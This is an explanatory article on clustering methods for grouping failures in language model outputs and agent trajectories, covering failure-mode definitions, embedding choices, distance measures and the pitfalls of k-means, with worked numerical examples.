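# Clustering methods for finding recurring failure modes in model outputs and agent trajectories

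## Failures, failure modes and clusters

Cluster analysis, or clustering, sorts items into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble other items. People who evaluate AI systems use it to group failures. One evaluation can produce thousands of wrong answers from a language model, or thousands of failed runs from an agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a database), which is too many to read. Once an algorithm has grouped similar failures, an evaluator can read a few from each group, count the group's members and decide what to fix first. This works only if the groups reflect why the failures happened, and failures can be similar in many ways that are unrelated to their causes.

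An output is what a model returns to a single prompt, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including the messages, the actions (such as tool calls) and the observations that came back. Each of these entries is a step. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 trajectories of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps in total, about 35 per run. They count a piece of reasoning and the action after it as one step, so the number of separate entries is higher.

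### Topic, outcome, error and cause

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains its system for diagnosing agent failures using the example of an agent that has to add up some figures and save a report. The agent works out the total, then stops without producing the file. The four invented runs below extend this example. In all of them the agent finishes the calculation.

| Run | Topic | Outcome | Error | Cause |
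|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales in a spreadsheet | No report | Stops before saving | The instruction to save a file has dropped out of the text the model can see |
| 2 | Orders in a database | No report | Stops before saving | Same as run 1 |
| 3 | Sales in a spreadsheet | No report | Stops before saving | The software around the model ends the run at the first message without a tool call |
| 4 | Sales in a spreadsheet | No report | Tries to save to a locked folder, then declares the job done | The model misreads the tool's error code as a success |

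A run's topic is what its task is about. Its outcome is the state at the end, its error is the wrong or missing step, and its cause is whatever produced that step and would produce it again. Grouping by outcome puts all four runs together. Grouping by topic is worse, because it separates runs 1 and 2, which have the same problem, and puts run 1 with run 4. Grouping by error is better, but it puts run 3 with runs 1 and 2. Repeating the instruction late in the run would fix runs 1 and 2 but not run 3, which needs a software change.

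A failure is one diagnosed error in an output or trajectory, and a single run may contain several. A failure mode is an error that recurs across failures because of a shared cause or mechanism. Runs 1 and 2 show the same failure mode, but run 3 shows a different one, even though the missing step looks the same. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team's earlier system for finding failures in model outputs, also defines a failure mode by how the model fails and not merely by what the input is about. A cluster is a group of items that an algorithm has put together, and it is only a candidate for a failure mode.

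Other papers use these words differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the error's "adjudged or hypothesized cause". Its "failure mode" is the form the departure takes, which in the example would be the missing report itself. Zhao and colleagues reserve "failure" for the final outcome of a run and "error" for a problematic step. Counts of failure modes from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

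An error can also occur many steps before the failure it causes becomes visible. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 1,184 failed runs and marked the decisive error in each, the one that in hindsight settled the result. In half of the runs, this error had occurred by step 7. The median run was past recovery at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. They also labelled what had triggered each decisive error, because the same observable error can have very different causes. A language model drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each trajectory and decided the final ones. Clustering is an attempt to reduce the amount of reading this requires.

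### Why a success rate cannot tell them apart

A success rate is the share of runs that pass a check on the outcome. All four runs in the table score zero because the file is missing, but the score doesn't show why it is missing. Two agents that each fail 40 out of 100 tasks have the same success rate, even if one skipped the save 40 times and the other made 40 unrelated mistakes. A single repair could prevent most of the first agent's failures but very few of the second's.

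In real evaluations, too, agents with similar overall scores can fail in different ways. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, gave agents tools that malfunctioned in ways a careful agent could work around. GLM-5.1 solved 42.0% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when tools returned results in an unexpected form (65.5% to 55.7%), while GLM-5.1 did better when tools crashed or timed out (41.1% to 33.2%). Tian and colleagues could break the scores down this way because they had planted the hazards and knew which task contained which, but failures from ordinary use have no such labels.

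*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) groups failed runs by the agent's behaviour. It describes each run by its path through a small set of states, such as editing or submitting, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the runs into two groups. Among 1,666 failed runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, 44% fell into a group of long runs stuck in a loop of edits. The other 56% were much shorter, and nearly all of them ended with the agent submitting a wrong answer. The two groups plausibly need different repairs. But the algorithm has to return two groups even if there aren't two kinds of failure. On a second collection of 123 failed runs, it put one run in one group and the other 122 in the second.

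Not every error leads to a bad outcome. *From Features to Actions* (2026) compares the success rates of agent runs with and without particular violations on an airline customer service benchmark. Runs in which the agent lost track of the task's state had a success rate 36 percentage points lower than runs in which it did not. Runs with a tool-use violation succeeded more often than runs without one, perhaps because agents that attempt harder operations make more small mistakes and recover from them. A large group of similar errors may therefore have little effect on whether runs succeed.

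One remedy is to sort failures into predefined categories. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, uses fixed rules to assign each failed run one dominant type. On average, 79.9% of the failures involve tool usage, 10.3% are wrong updates to a record, 7.0% leave the user's request incompletely resolved, and 2.9% lack the change that the task required. This improves on a bare success rate, but a category that holds four fifths of the failures is too broad for an engineer to know what to fix. In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues found that 264 failures labelled "incomplete" were spread over 163 of the groups their method formed. However, that averages fewer than two of these failures per group, and a group with only one failure doesn't show that the failure recurs.

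### From program profiles to agent runs

Cluster analysis goes back to anthropology and psychology in the 1930s. Around 2000, software testers applied it to failures by clustering execution profiles, which record what a program did during one run, such as how often each function ran. In *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski (2001) used the clusters to choose which runs a tester should check. Sampling runs from the clusters found more failures than simple random sampling. Adaptive sampling, which uses the failures found so far to choose the next runs, worked best.

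Two years later, Podgurski, Leon and colleagues (2003) addressed how to sort failures rather than how to find them. In *Automated support for classifying software failure reports*, they grouped the profiles of runs already known to have failed, aiming to put failures with the same or similar causes together. They used the groups to estimate how often each defect caused failures and how severe it was. Their results on three large programs suggested that the strategy can be effective.

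Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Indexing Noncrashing Failures*, then gave the task a formal statement, which carries over to AI systems almost unchanged. There are *n* failures *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and *m* faults. A function Φ gives the true cause of each failure, so that Φ(*x*) = *k* means that fault *k* produced failure *x*. Nobody knows Φ, and finding it out takes expensive manual diagnosis. An automatic method replaces it with two functions of its own:

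- a signature function φ, which turns a failure into something comparable, such as a profile or a list of numbers;
- a distance function *D*, which gives a number for how far apart two signatures lie.

Liu and colleagues usually require *D* to behave like ordinary distance, meaning that it is never negative, is zero only for identical signatures, is the same in both directions, and is never shorter through a third signature than direct. The method does well if failures with the same Φ are close together and failures with different Φ are far apart.

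Crashes are easy to group because the point in the code where the program crashed is a good signature, which is missing when a program finishes normally with a wrong answer. Podgurski and colleagues had compared whole profiles, but Liu and colleagues objected that most of a profile is unrelated to the fault, so runs with different faults can look much alike, especially before the fault takes effect. The unsaved report is an example, since the run ends normally and nearly every step in it (opening the spreadsheet, reading the column, adding it up) was correct. Liu and colleagues also assume, for clarity, that each failure is caused by a single fault, which is often untrue for agents.

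In slice discovery, a related practice for classifiers, machine learning researchers look for coherent groups of inputs on which a model does unusually badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. But a slice is a group of inputs, and runs 1 and 2 had the same fault on different inputs. Researchers studying language-model outputs, and later agent runs, have increasingly grouped descriptions of what went wrong instead.

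### The usual pipeline

The procedure has six stages: collect the failures, describe them, embed the descriptions, cluster the embeddings, name the clusters and check them. Collecting means running the system on many tasks and keeping the outputs or trajectories that fail a check. A language model usually writes the descriptions. It compares the output with the correct answer, or reads the trajectory, and describes the error in a sentence or two.

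An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the description "computed the total, wrote no file" becomes (0.9, 0.1), "queried the orders, never exported them" becomes (0.8, 0.2), and "converted euros at the wrong rate" becomes (0.1, 0.9). The straight-line distance between the first two is √(0.1² + 0.1²), about 0.14. Between the first and the third it is √(0.8² + 0.8²), about 1.13. A clustering algorithm works only from numbers like these, so it can't use any detail of a run that the description left out.

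ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, applies most of these stages to model outputs. It joins each question to a description of the error, embeds the combined text and clusters the embeddings. To name a cluster, a language model receives a few failures from the cluster's center and others from its edge, with each edge failure paired with the most similar case that the target model got right. The pairs are meant to keep the name from being too broad. Huang and colleagues warn that a cluster may still mix several error mechanisms or rest on a spurious correlation, so the clusters need to be checked. Someone can read the members, compare the clusters with known causes, or run new tasks to see whether the error recurs.

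Some methods skip stages. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a simple version for agent runs that embeds only the short titles of failure modes. Each title starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance until no pair lies within a threshold of 0.35. The result is sensitive to that threshold, and a title can omit the context needed to distinguish two failures. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, uses a language model to describe the earliest step at which the agent did something clearly wrong. Human reviewers sort these descriptions into categories with written rules for what belongs, and a model then assigns each description to a category.

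### Three ideas of what a cluster is

Clustering algorithms disagree about what they are looking for, and three families of them matter most for failures.

In centroid-based clustering, each item belongs to the cluster whose centroid, the average position of its items, is nearest. The standard algorithm, k-means, splits the data into *k* clusters by minimising the squared distances between items and their centroids. The evaluator has to supply *k*.

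In a mixture model, the data come from several probability distributions, and a cluster is the set of items that came from one of them. Each failure gets a probability of belonging to each cluster, so a borderline failure doesn't have to be assigned to only one.

In density-based clustering, a cluster is a crowded region with emptier space around it. DBSCAN builds clusters from items that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius. HDBSCAN is a hierarchical version that lets clusters differ in density. Both label isolated items as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster.

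It is hard to tell which of these ideas is right on real failures, because their true causes are unknown. In artificial data, the cause of every failure is known. In this example, each failure is a single number, as if its embedding had only one entry. There are 1,000 failures, each with exactly one of two causes. The common cause produces 900 failures spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the rare cause produces 100 spread evenly from 11.9 to 12.1. The common failures are varied, like those from a broad habit that shows up in many kinds of tasks, while the rare ones are nearly identical. A person who plots the failures on a line can see the two groups at once because none fall between 10 and 11.9, though real failures are seldom so tidy.

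## What makes two failures similar

Each failure in the artificial data is a single number, but real failures consist of prompts, outputs and long records of tool calls. An evaluator has to choose which of this text to turn into numbers, and that choice determines which failures are close together.

### Which text to embed

In the table of unsaved reports, run 1 has the same cause as run 2, which is on a different topic, and the same topic as run 4, which has a different cause. Which of the two it is more similar to depends on how similarity is defined. Suppose the evaluator reduces each text to five keywords and takes the similarity of two runs to be the share of keywords they have in common.

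| Text | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 4 | Similarity of 1 and 2 | Similarity of 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | add, sales, spreadsheet, save, report | add, orders, database, save, report | add, sales, spreadsheet, save, report | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Final message | March, sales, total, 5310, euros | March, orders, total, 388, units | sales, total, euros, report, saved | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Summary of actions | open, spreadsheet, read, add, stop | query, database, read, add, stop | open, spreadsheet, add, write, stop | 0.6 | 0.8 |
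| Explanation of the error | lost, save, instruction, stopped, early | lost, export, instruction, stopped, early | misread, save, error, claimed, success | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Run 1's nearest neighbour is run 4 in the first three rows and run 2 in the last. An evaluator looking for failure modes wants the last row, but an explanation can be wrong if it is based on incomplete evidence. For example, a language model that reads only the messages and tool calls would probably explain run 3, which the surrounding software cut short, in the same words as run 1, and the two runs would then look almost identical.

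In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues embed a summary of the failure together with its proposed cause, the condition that triggered it, the stage of the task, and the action that would have corrected it. Including the correction helps separate failures that look alike but need different repairs.

Even so, the topic can affect the clusters, because a description of an error usually mentions what the agent was working on. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used a language model to describe 700 failed conversations between cooperating agents, with a prompt that suggested no types of failure. It embedded the descriptions with TF-IDF, which counts words and word pairs and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. It chose 16 clusters because that was the smallest number at which each cluster had a single dominant family of tasks. An error that occurs in two families would therefore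 tend to end up in two clusters.

Topic and type of error sometimes go together. For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had a language model criticise individual reasoning steps. They embedded its descriptions of more than 30,000 faulty steps, clustered them into 138 groups and reduced these by hand to eight categories. In two datasets of logic questions from exams, at least 98% of the errors were faulty deductions. In two datasets that require looking up facts across several passages, at least 97% were mishandled evidence. Pham and colleagues attribute this to task design, which is plausible, but an embedding that mainly captured topic would produce a similar split.

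A more drastic remedy is to throw most of the text away. *ReasonOps* clusters only the first three tokens (words or pieces of words) of each sentence in 44,662 reasoning traces from 12 models. The resulting clusters correspond to seven general moves, such as backtracking and hypothesizing. Discarding the rest of each sentence removes most of the information about the topic, but also most of the information about what went wrong.

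*Self-Harness* (2026) groups failed runs only if their signatures match exactly, instead of using semantic similarity. Each signature consists of the reason the checker gave for failing the run, the agent behaviour connected to that reason and the causal status of that behaviour. This rule is clear, but it depends on consistent labels. Huang and colleagues decided against exact matching when checking whether an error had recurred, because labels such as "inconsistent-timing-artifact" and "invalid-timing-artifact" can describe the same failure.

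### Wrong for the same reason

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) tries to define a shared cause without relying on descriptions. It addresses slice discovery for classifiers and requires slices to be coherent, meaning that the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". It treats two errors as having the same reason if the same training examples pushed the model towards or away from both.

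Their method, InfEmbed, starts from influence functions. An influence function estimates how much the model's loss (a measure of how wrong it is) on a test example *z* would change if someone removed the training example *z*′ and retrained the model:

*I*(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space that increases the loss on *z* fastest, and *H* is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The influence explanation *E*(*z*) lists the influence of every training example on *z*, which makes it too long to cluster easily. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate *H*⁻¹ and compute a much shorter list μ(*z*), the influence embedding, usually with 100 entries. Multiplying the matching entries of μ(*z*′) and μ(*z*) and adding the products gives the approximate influence.

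The shorter list is a safe substitute in one direction. For some constant *C*, any two test examples satisfy

‖*E*(*z*₁) − *E*(*z*₂)‖² ≤ *C* ‖μ(*z*₁) − μ(*z*₂)‖²

so examples with close embeddings can't have very different influence explanations. InfEmbed then runs k-means on the embeddings.

If only the last layer of the network is used, the measure of similarity simplifies to the product of two terms, (*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) and *x*·*x*′, where *y* is the correct label, *p* holds the model's predicted probabilities and *x* is the last layer's representation of the input. Suppose a news classifier gives "world" a probability of 0.9 and "business" 0.1 on a story whose correct label is "business". With "business" as the first entry, *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9). The first term is 1.62 if a second story has the same error, and −1.62 if the classifier instead gives "business" 0.9 on a "world"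 story. Two errors are therefore similar when the model mistakes one label for the same other label on inputs with similar representations.

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 image and medical models with planted errors. They measured what fraction of the top ten examples in a discovered slice belonged to the planted slice. InfEmbed beat Domino, then the best method on that benchmark, in eight of nine settings. For natural images with an under-represented class, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.65. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted blind spots, against 85% for the previous best method, PlaneSpot. However, its false discovery rate was also higher, at 0.15 against PlaneSpot's 0.07.

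Wang and colleagues also tried other clustering algorithms on the same embeddings. DBSCAN found 92% of the blind spots, and spectral clustering, which divides a graph of similarities, found 89%. On this benchmark, at least, the choice of algorithm made little difference once the representation was good.

Grouping by this kind of similarity put misclassified vine snakes and misclassified analog clocks in the same slice of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training examples most harmful to the slice all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. Grouping by topic would not have put the two together. A person still had to inspect those training examples to identify the feature responsible.

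InfEmbed needs the model's gradients and its training data, and an evaluator who uses a commercial language model normally has neither. InfEmbed would also miss the cause of run 3, which lay outside the model. People who study agents still require errors in a group to share a reason, but they usually get the reason from a written diagnosis.

### Runs, steps and errors

An evaluator also has to choose what counts as one item. If the item is an agent's whole run, a single vector for a long run tends to hide a brief error. Suppose a run has 35 steps, each step has a vector of length 1, and the run's vector is their average. If two runs differ in only one step, and the vectors for the two versions of that step point in unrelated directions, those vectors are √2, or about 1.41, apart. The run vectors are then only 1.41 ÷ 35, or about 0.04, apart. If ten steps differ in that same way because one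 agent used a database and the other a spreadsheet, the gap is ten times as large. The plain average is a simplification of what real embedding models do, but many models also cut off text beyond a maximum length, which can remove the end of a run.

Clustering single steps avoids the averaging, but it requires deciding which steps failed. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) clusters every sentence of a model's reasoning and gives each cluster a correctness rate, the share of its sentences that come from solutions with the right final answer. It counts every sentence in a wrong solution as failed, on the grounds that one error invalidates the whole chain. But in a test set from Pham and colleagues, 49.5% of the traces with at least one faulty step still ended in the correct answer. They had picked traces on which model judges disagreed, so the figure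 may differ elsewhere, but it suggests that a final answer is a poor label for a step. Such labels often count faulty steps as correct, and they count sound steps as failed when a later error leads to a wrong answer. A cluster may also have a low rate only because its sentences are typical of hard problems.

The third option is to diagnose the errors first and embed only those. *AgentCompass* (2025), a tool for monitoring agents in production, embeds each identified error separately before clustering. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) builds its error types from explanations of the specific passages where an agent went wrong, rather than from whether the final answer was correct. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) selects the recorded observations around each failure, uses a model that reads images to describe a likely cause in words,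 and then groups these descriptions.

Treating each error as a separate item fits the definition of a failure as one diagnosed error, and it lets a run contribute to several clusters. If an early mistake leads to three later ones, a single run can supply four items, so a cluster of 40 errors may represent far fewer than 40 runs. If the diagnosis picks the wrong step, the clustering cannot detect the mistake.

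### Keeping the order of steps

Some failures depend on the order of an agent's steps. A coding agent that tests, edits and then submits has handed in an untested change, even though it took the same steps as an agent that edits, tests and then submits. Averaging the step vectors gives the same result for both runs, so the average can't be used to distinguish them.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. It can exaggerate the difference between sequences of different lengths. A run stuck repeating the action "edit" 30 times is 20 away from a run stuck repeating it 10 times, but the 10-action run is only 9 away from "edit, test, submit". Dividing by the length of the longer sequence corrects this in the example, since the two stuck runs are then 0.67 apart and the 10-action run is 0.9 away from "edit, test, submit".

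Edit distance treats any two steps as either the same or different, so each step first needs a label. For web agents, the page address can serve as the label. In *AgentDiagnose*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2025) draw each run as a timeline of the pages the agent visited. The timeline of one failed run shows the agent looping between a login page and a search page. The agent had used the search page successfully earlier, so the researchers suspect a problem with the login.

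Clustering can also supply the labels. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses k-means to sort reasoning steps into seven clusters, so each trace becomes a sequence of cluster numbers, or states. A Markov model then describes how likely each state is to follow another. *TRACES* (2026) tags steps by type and finds that incorrect solutions to math problems have a more varied mix of step types and more loops than correct ones.

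States found by clustering may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) clustered a model's internal activations for each sentence of its reasoning into 12 groups, then compared the groups with separate labels for what each of 20,366 sentences was doing. The normalised mutual information between the two was 0.131, where 0 means unrelated groupings and 1 means identical ones. The clusters were still somewhat informative, since one of them held 14.0% of the sentences in which the model committed to a decision and only 5.9% of comparison sentences from similar positions. However, the cluster's number alone doesn't show what those sentences have in common.

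In *Global CoT analysis*, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sequence of steps in a reasoning trace carries useful information. They generated 1,000 traces for the same prompt, split them into short chunks and clustered the chunks, so that "1+2=3" and "2+1=3" would count as the same step. Each trace could then be represented as a walk through a graph of clusters. Their first version merged any chunks that were similar enough, which linked slightly different sentences into long chains whose first and last sentences had nothing in common. They then required every pair of chunks in a cluster to have a similarity of at least 0.75, and used a language model for borderline merges between clusters.

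To test the graph, they predicted from the beginning of a trace how often the model would go on to reach the right answer. They based the prediction on the 20 traces that best matched that beginning. They scored matches using the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of clusters that appears in both in the same order, possibly with gaps, and gave more weight to clusters strongly associated with one answer.

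Across six test puzzles, the graph had the lowest average error of the methods tested, though a language model given 20 sample traces did about as well. Comparing texts as single vectors did worse than always guessing 50%, which fits the worry about one vector per run. Comparing separate sentences without clustering them also did worse than guessing, so splitting up the trace was evidently not enough. Allowing gaps in the match made little difference, but comparing only with the start of each stored trace made the predictions much worse.

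Tyagi and colleagues also tried a coarser version in which the states are a handful of strategies. In one puzzle, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It can convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two, or count four binary digits for each base-16 digit and subtract one for the leading zero. Many traces switched repeatedly between the two strategies, giving sequences such as 1-0-1-0-1, often because the model was checking its work. This version leaves out the wording and the arithmetic, so it also misses any arithmetic errors.

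### Compact trace documents

To cluster whole runs, teams can write a short document about each run and embed that document. OpenAI demonstrates this in a developer cookbook tutorial that uses a simulated business taking orders for electric cars. A coordinating agent passes each order to specialist agents for pricing, supply, compliance and similar matters. Of 1,000 simulated orders, 992 had records complete enough to use.

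A raw record may contain hundreds of events, long model responses and repeated status updates. The document used for clustering keeps the order type, the route, the market conditions at the time, the outcome and its severity, important handoffs between agents, problems noted by reviewers or automatic checks, and a short summary of how the run moved from state to state. As OpenAI points out, the choice of what to keep limits which patterns clustering can find. It can find routing patterns and failures to react to the market because the document includes handoffs and market conditions. The tutorial recommends working on the documents because better ones usually help more than more complicated clustering settings. It doesn't measure this, but the advice agrees with the SpotCheck results for InfEmbed.

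Including the order type in the document also weakens a later comparison in the tutorial. After clustering, OpenAI computes a "lift" for each pattern, which is the pattern's share among orders of one type divided by its share among all clustered orders. A high lift, such as 3, may arise because the clustering grouped the orders by type. It would be much more informative if the type were left out of the document and used only in the comparison.

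### Cosine and Euclidean distance

Once each failure is a vector, the evaluator needs a measure of how far apart two vectors are. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖*a* − *b*‖ = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + … + (*a*_d − *b*_d)²)

where *d* is the number of entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and cosine distance is 1 minus that:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*·*b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

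Each keyword list in the earlier table can be written as a vector of ones and zeros with length √5. The cosine similarity of two lists is then the number of shared keywords divided by 5, which is the similarity given in the table.

The measures differ in how they treat length. The vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (1.8, 0.2) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, but their Euclidean distance is about 0.91. If every vector has length 1, the difference almost disappears. Expanding the square gives

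‖*a* − *b*‖² = ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2 *a*·*b* = 2 − 2 cos(*a*, *b*)

so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. The researchers behind *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* scaled their embeddings to length 1 before clustering, which makes the choice between the two largely a matter of convenience. A threshold still needs converting, since a cosine distance of 0.35 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √0.7, or about 0.84. Cosine distance also breaks one of the rules that Liu and colleagues set for a distance. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the two short hops add up to 0.59, but the direct distance is 1.

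### When all distances look alike

Embeddings often have 1,000 entries or more, and in that many dimensions the distances between items can become nearly equal because the differences in individual entries average out. If the entries are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared difference in one entry has an average of 1/6 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. The squared distance over *d* entries then has an average proportional to *d* but a standard deviation proportional only to √*d*. The standard deviation is 84% of the average with two entries but under 4% with 1,000, where a failure's nearest neighbour is barely closer than its farthest.

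This result assumes that the entries vary independently, that no small group of entries dominates, and that all the items come from one population. Embeddings of failures meet none of these conditions exactly. Their entries are correlated, so the embeddings behave as if they had fewer dimensions, and failures with different causes may form separate groups.

More dimensions can even help if the groups differ in many of them. In the same example, the average squared distance over 1,000 entries is 167, with a standard deviation of about 6. Shifting one group by 0.2 in every entry adds 40 to its squared distance from the other group, which is easy to detect, but shifting it by 1 in a single entry adds only 1, which is too small to detect. An error that affects a small part of the embedding is like the single-entry shift, and removing irrelevant text from the description helps detect it more than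 changing the distance formula would.

Embeddings from one collection may also share a direction just because the texts are all of one kind. Every description of an agent failure, for example, mentions an agent, a task and something going wrong. Suppose two equally common failure modes have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The large first entry reflects what all the descriptions share, and the cosine similarity between the modes is 0.8. Subtracting the mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity drops to −1.

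In ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues subtract the mean and then scale each vector to length 1. They tested this on 12 hand-labelled failures from three failure modes. Before these steps, the average cosine similarity was 0.704 within a mode and 0.656 between modes, a gap of 0.048. After them, the averages were 0.027 and −0.135, a gap of 0.162. The sample is very small, but the change is in the direction the geometry predicts.

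Subtracting the mean moves every vector by the same amount, so it doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them. It does change cosine similarities, and it changes Euclidean distances if the evaluator rescales the vectors afterwards. It can also make a very common failure mode harder to find. If 90% of the failures are at (3, 1) and 10% at (3, −1), the mean is (3, 0.8), and subtracting it leaves the common failures at (0, 0.2). Random differences in wording could easily be larger than 0.2, and rescaling the vectors would then scatter the common failures in all directions.

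## Clusters as groups around a centre: k-means

Once each failure is a vector, k-means is often the first algorithm an evaluator tries. It divides the failures into *k* clusters and represents cluster *j* by its centroid *c*ⱼ. The aim is to make the following total, the cost, as small as possible:

cost = Σⱼ Σ ‖*x* − *c*ⱼ‖²

where the inner sum runs over the failures *x* in cluster *j*. Each failure adds the squared Euclidean distance to its own centroid. Because of the squaring, one failure at a distance of 10 adds as much as 100 failures at a distance of 1.

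Trying every possible division takes too long for more than a few dozen failures. Qian, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means*, note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that finds the best division quickly on every dataset. In practice people use Lloyd's algorithm, which is fast but can stop at a poor division.

### Lloyd's algorithm

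1. Choose *k* of the failures as the starting centroids.
2. Assign every failure to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the failures now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no failure changes cluster.

Steps 2 and 3 never increase the total squared distance between the failures and their centres. Step 2 assigns each failure to its nearest centre, and step 3 moves each centre to the average of its group, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the group's members. There are a finite number of ways to divide the failures into groups, so the algorithm eventually stops.

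*Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (Li, Metel and Takeda, 2025) gives a small example in which k-means stops even though moving one item would improve the clustering. Five items lie at −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, and the two starting centroids are at 0 and 2.5. The first three items are nearest to 0 and the other two to 2.5, so the centroids move to the averages, −2 and 2. No item is now closer to the other centroid, so the algorithm stops, with the sum of squared distances from items to their centroids at 8.5. Moving the item at 0 into the second cluster would lower that sum to about 5.2, but the item is exactly 2 away from both centroids, and the algorithm's rule for ties keeps it where it is.

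Lloyd's algorithm can stop before it reaches even a local optimum, a division that no small change would improve, although textbooks often say that it reaches one. The example shows this happening with an exact tie, which is rare in real data. A more common problem is that step 2 evaluates each move with the centroids fixed. Moving a failure to another cluster also moves both clusters' centroids, and this can lower the total squared distance to the centroids even when the failure is closer to its old centroid. The algorithm doesn't check for such moves or for larger rearrangements.

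Qian and colleagues proved that, for well-separated groups of equal size, essentially every bad local optimum has the form shown in the following example. Three equally common groups of failures are centred on −2, 0 and 2, each stretching 0.3 to either side, and two of the three centroids end up in the first group, at −2.15 and −1.85. The third has to cover both of the other groups, so it settles at 1. The halfway point between −1.85 and 1 is −0.425, and the middle group starts at −0.3, so none of its failures change cluster. The algorithm stops there, although the cost is about 23 times that of the correct division. An evaluator would see the first failure mode split in two and the other two merged, even though they are unrelated.

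The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several different starts and keep the result with the lowest total squared distance between points and their centroids. The k-means++ method also helps by choosing starting centroids that tend to be far apart. Li and colleagues compared starts on 2,000 newsgroup posts, which are closer to written failure descriptions than most test data. With 50 clusters, the total averaged about 732,000 from random starts and 439,000 with k-means++. After the algorithm had stopped, properly checking moves of single points between clusters reduced it to 392,000. Two evaluators who each run k-means once on the same failures may therefore report quite different clusters.

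### Boundaries halfway between centroids

A better start doesn't help if the division with the lowest cost is itself wrong. This can happen because of where k-means puts the boundaries between clusters. A failure *x* is on the boundary between centroids *a* and *b* if it is equally far from both, so that ‖*x* − *a*‖² = ‖*x* − *b*‖². Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖*x*‖² leaves

2(*b* − *a*)·*x* = ‖*b*‖² − ‖*a*‖²

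This equation has no squares of *x*, so the boundary is flat. It is a point in one dimension, a straight line in two, and a plane in three. It crosses the line from *a* to *b* halfway along, at a right angle. Once the centroids are fixed, neither the number of failures in each cluster nor their spread affects the boundary.

In the artificial data, 900 common failures are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 100 rare ones lie between 11.9 and 12.1. Suppose the algorithm starts with the correct centroids, 5 and 12. The boundary is then at 8.5, and the 135 common failures above it move to the rare cluster. This pulls that cluster's centroid down to about 10.4, which moves the boundary to 7.3, and then to 6.7 in the next round. The boundary settles near 5.9.

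K-means splits the wide, common group because this reduces the total squared distance to the centroids by far more than mixing the two causes increases it. With the two causes kept apart, the total is about 7,500, almost all of it from the common group, whose failures have an average squared distance of 8.33 from their centroid. Cutting the common group at 5.5 and joining its upper part to the rare failures lowers the total to about 3,380, of which the lower cluster contributes 1,248 and the upper one 2,132. A cut at 5.9 lowers it slightly further, to 3,348.

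The resulting clusters hold about 527 and 473 failures, though the causes produced 900 and 100. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls this tendency towards clusters of similar size the "uniform effect". Someone who reads only the failures nearest the second centroid, at about 8.8, will see nothing but common ones. The rare failures are at the cluster's outer edge, so it helps to read examples from there too.

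### Long groups and short ones

K-means can also split failures wrongly when the groups are elongated. Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, one for the topic of the task and one for the type of error. Two equally common errors are 1 apart, and each is spread evenly across topics from 0 to 10, so the failures form two long parallel lines. Grouping them by error gives an average squared distance to the cluster centre of 8.33. Cutting both lines in the middle, which groups the failures by topic and mixes the errors, gives 2.33, so k-means returns the topics. Grouping by error would give the lower average only if the errors were more than 5 apart, half the spread of the topics.

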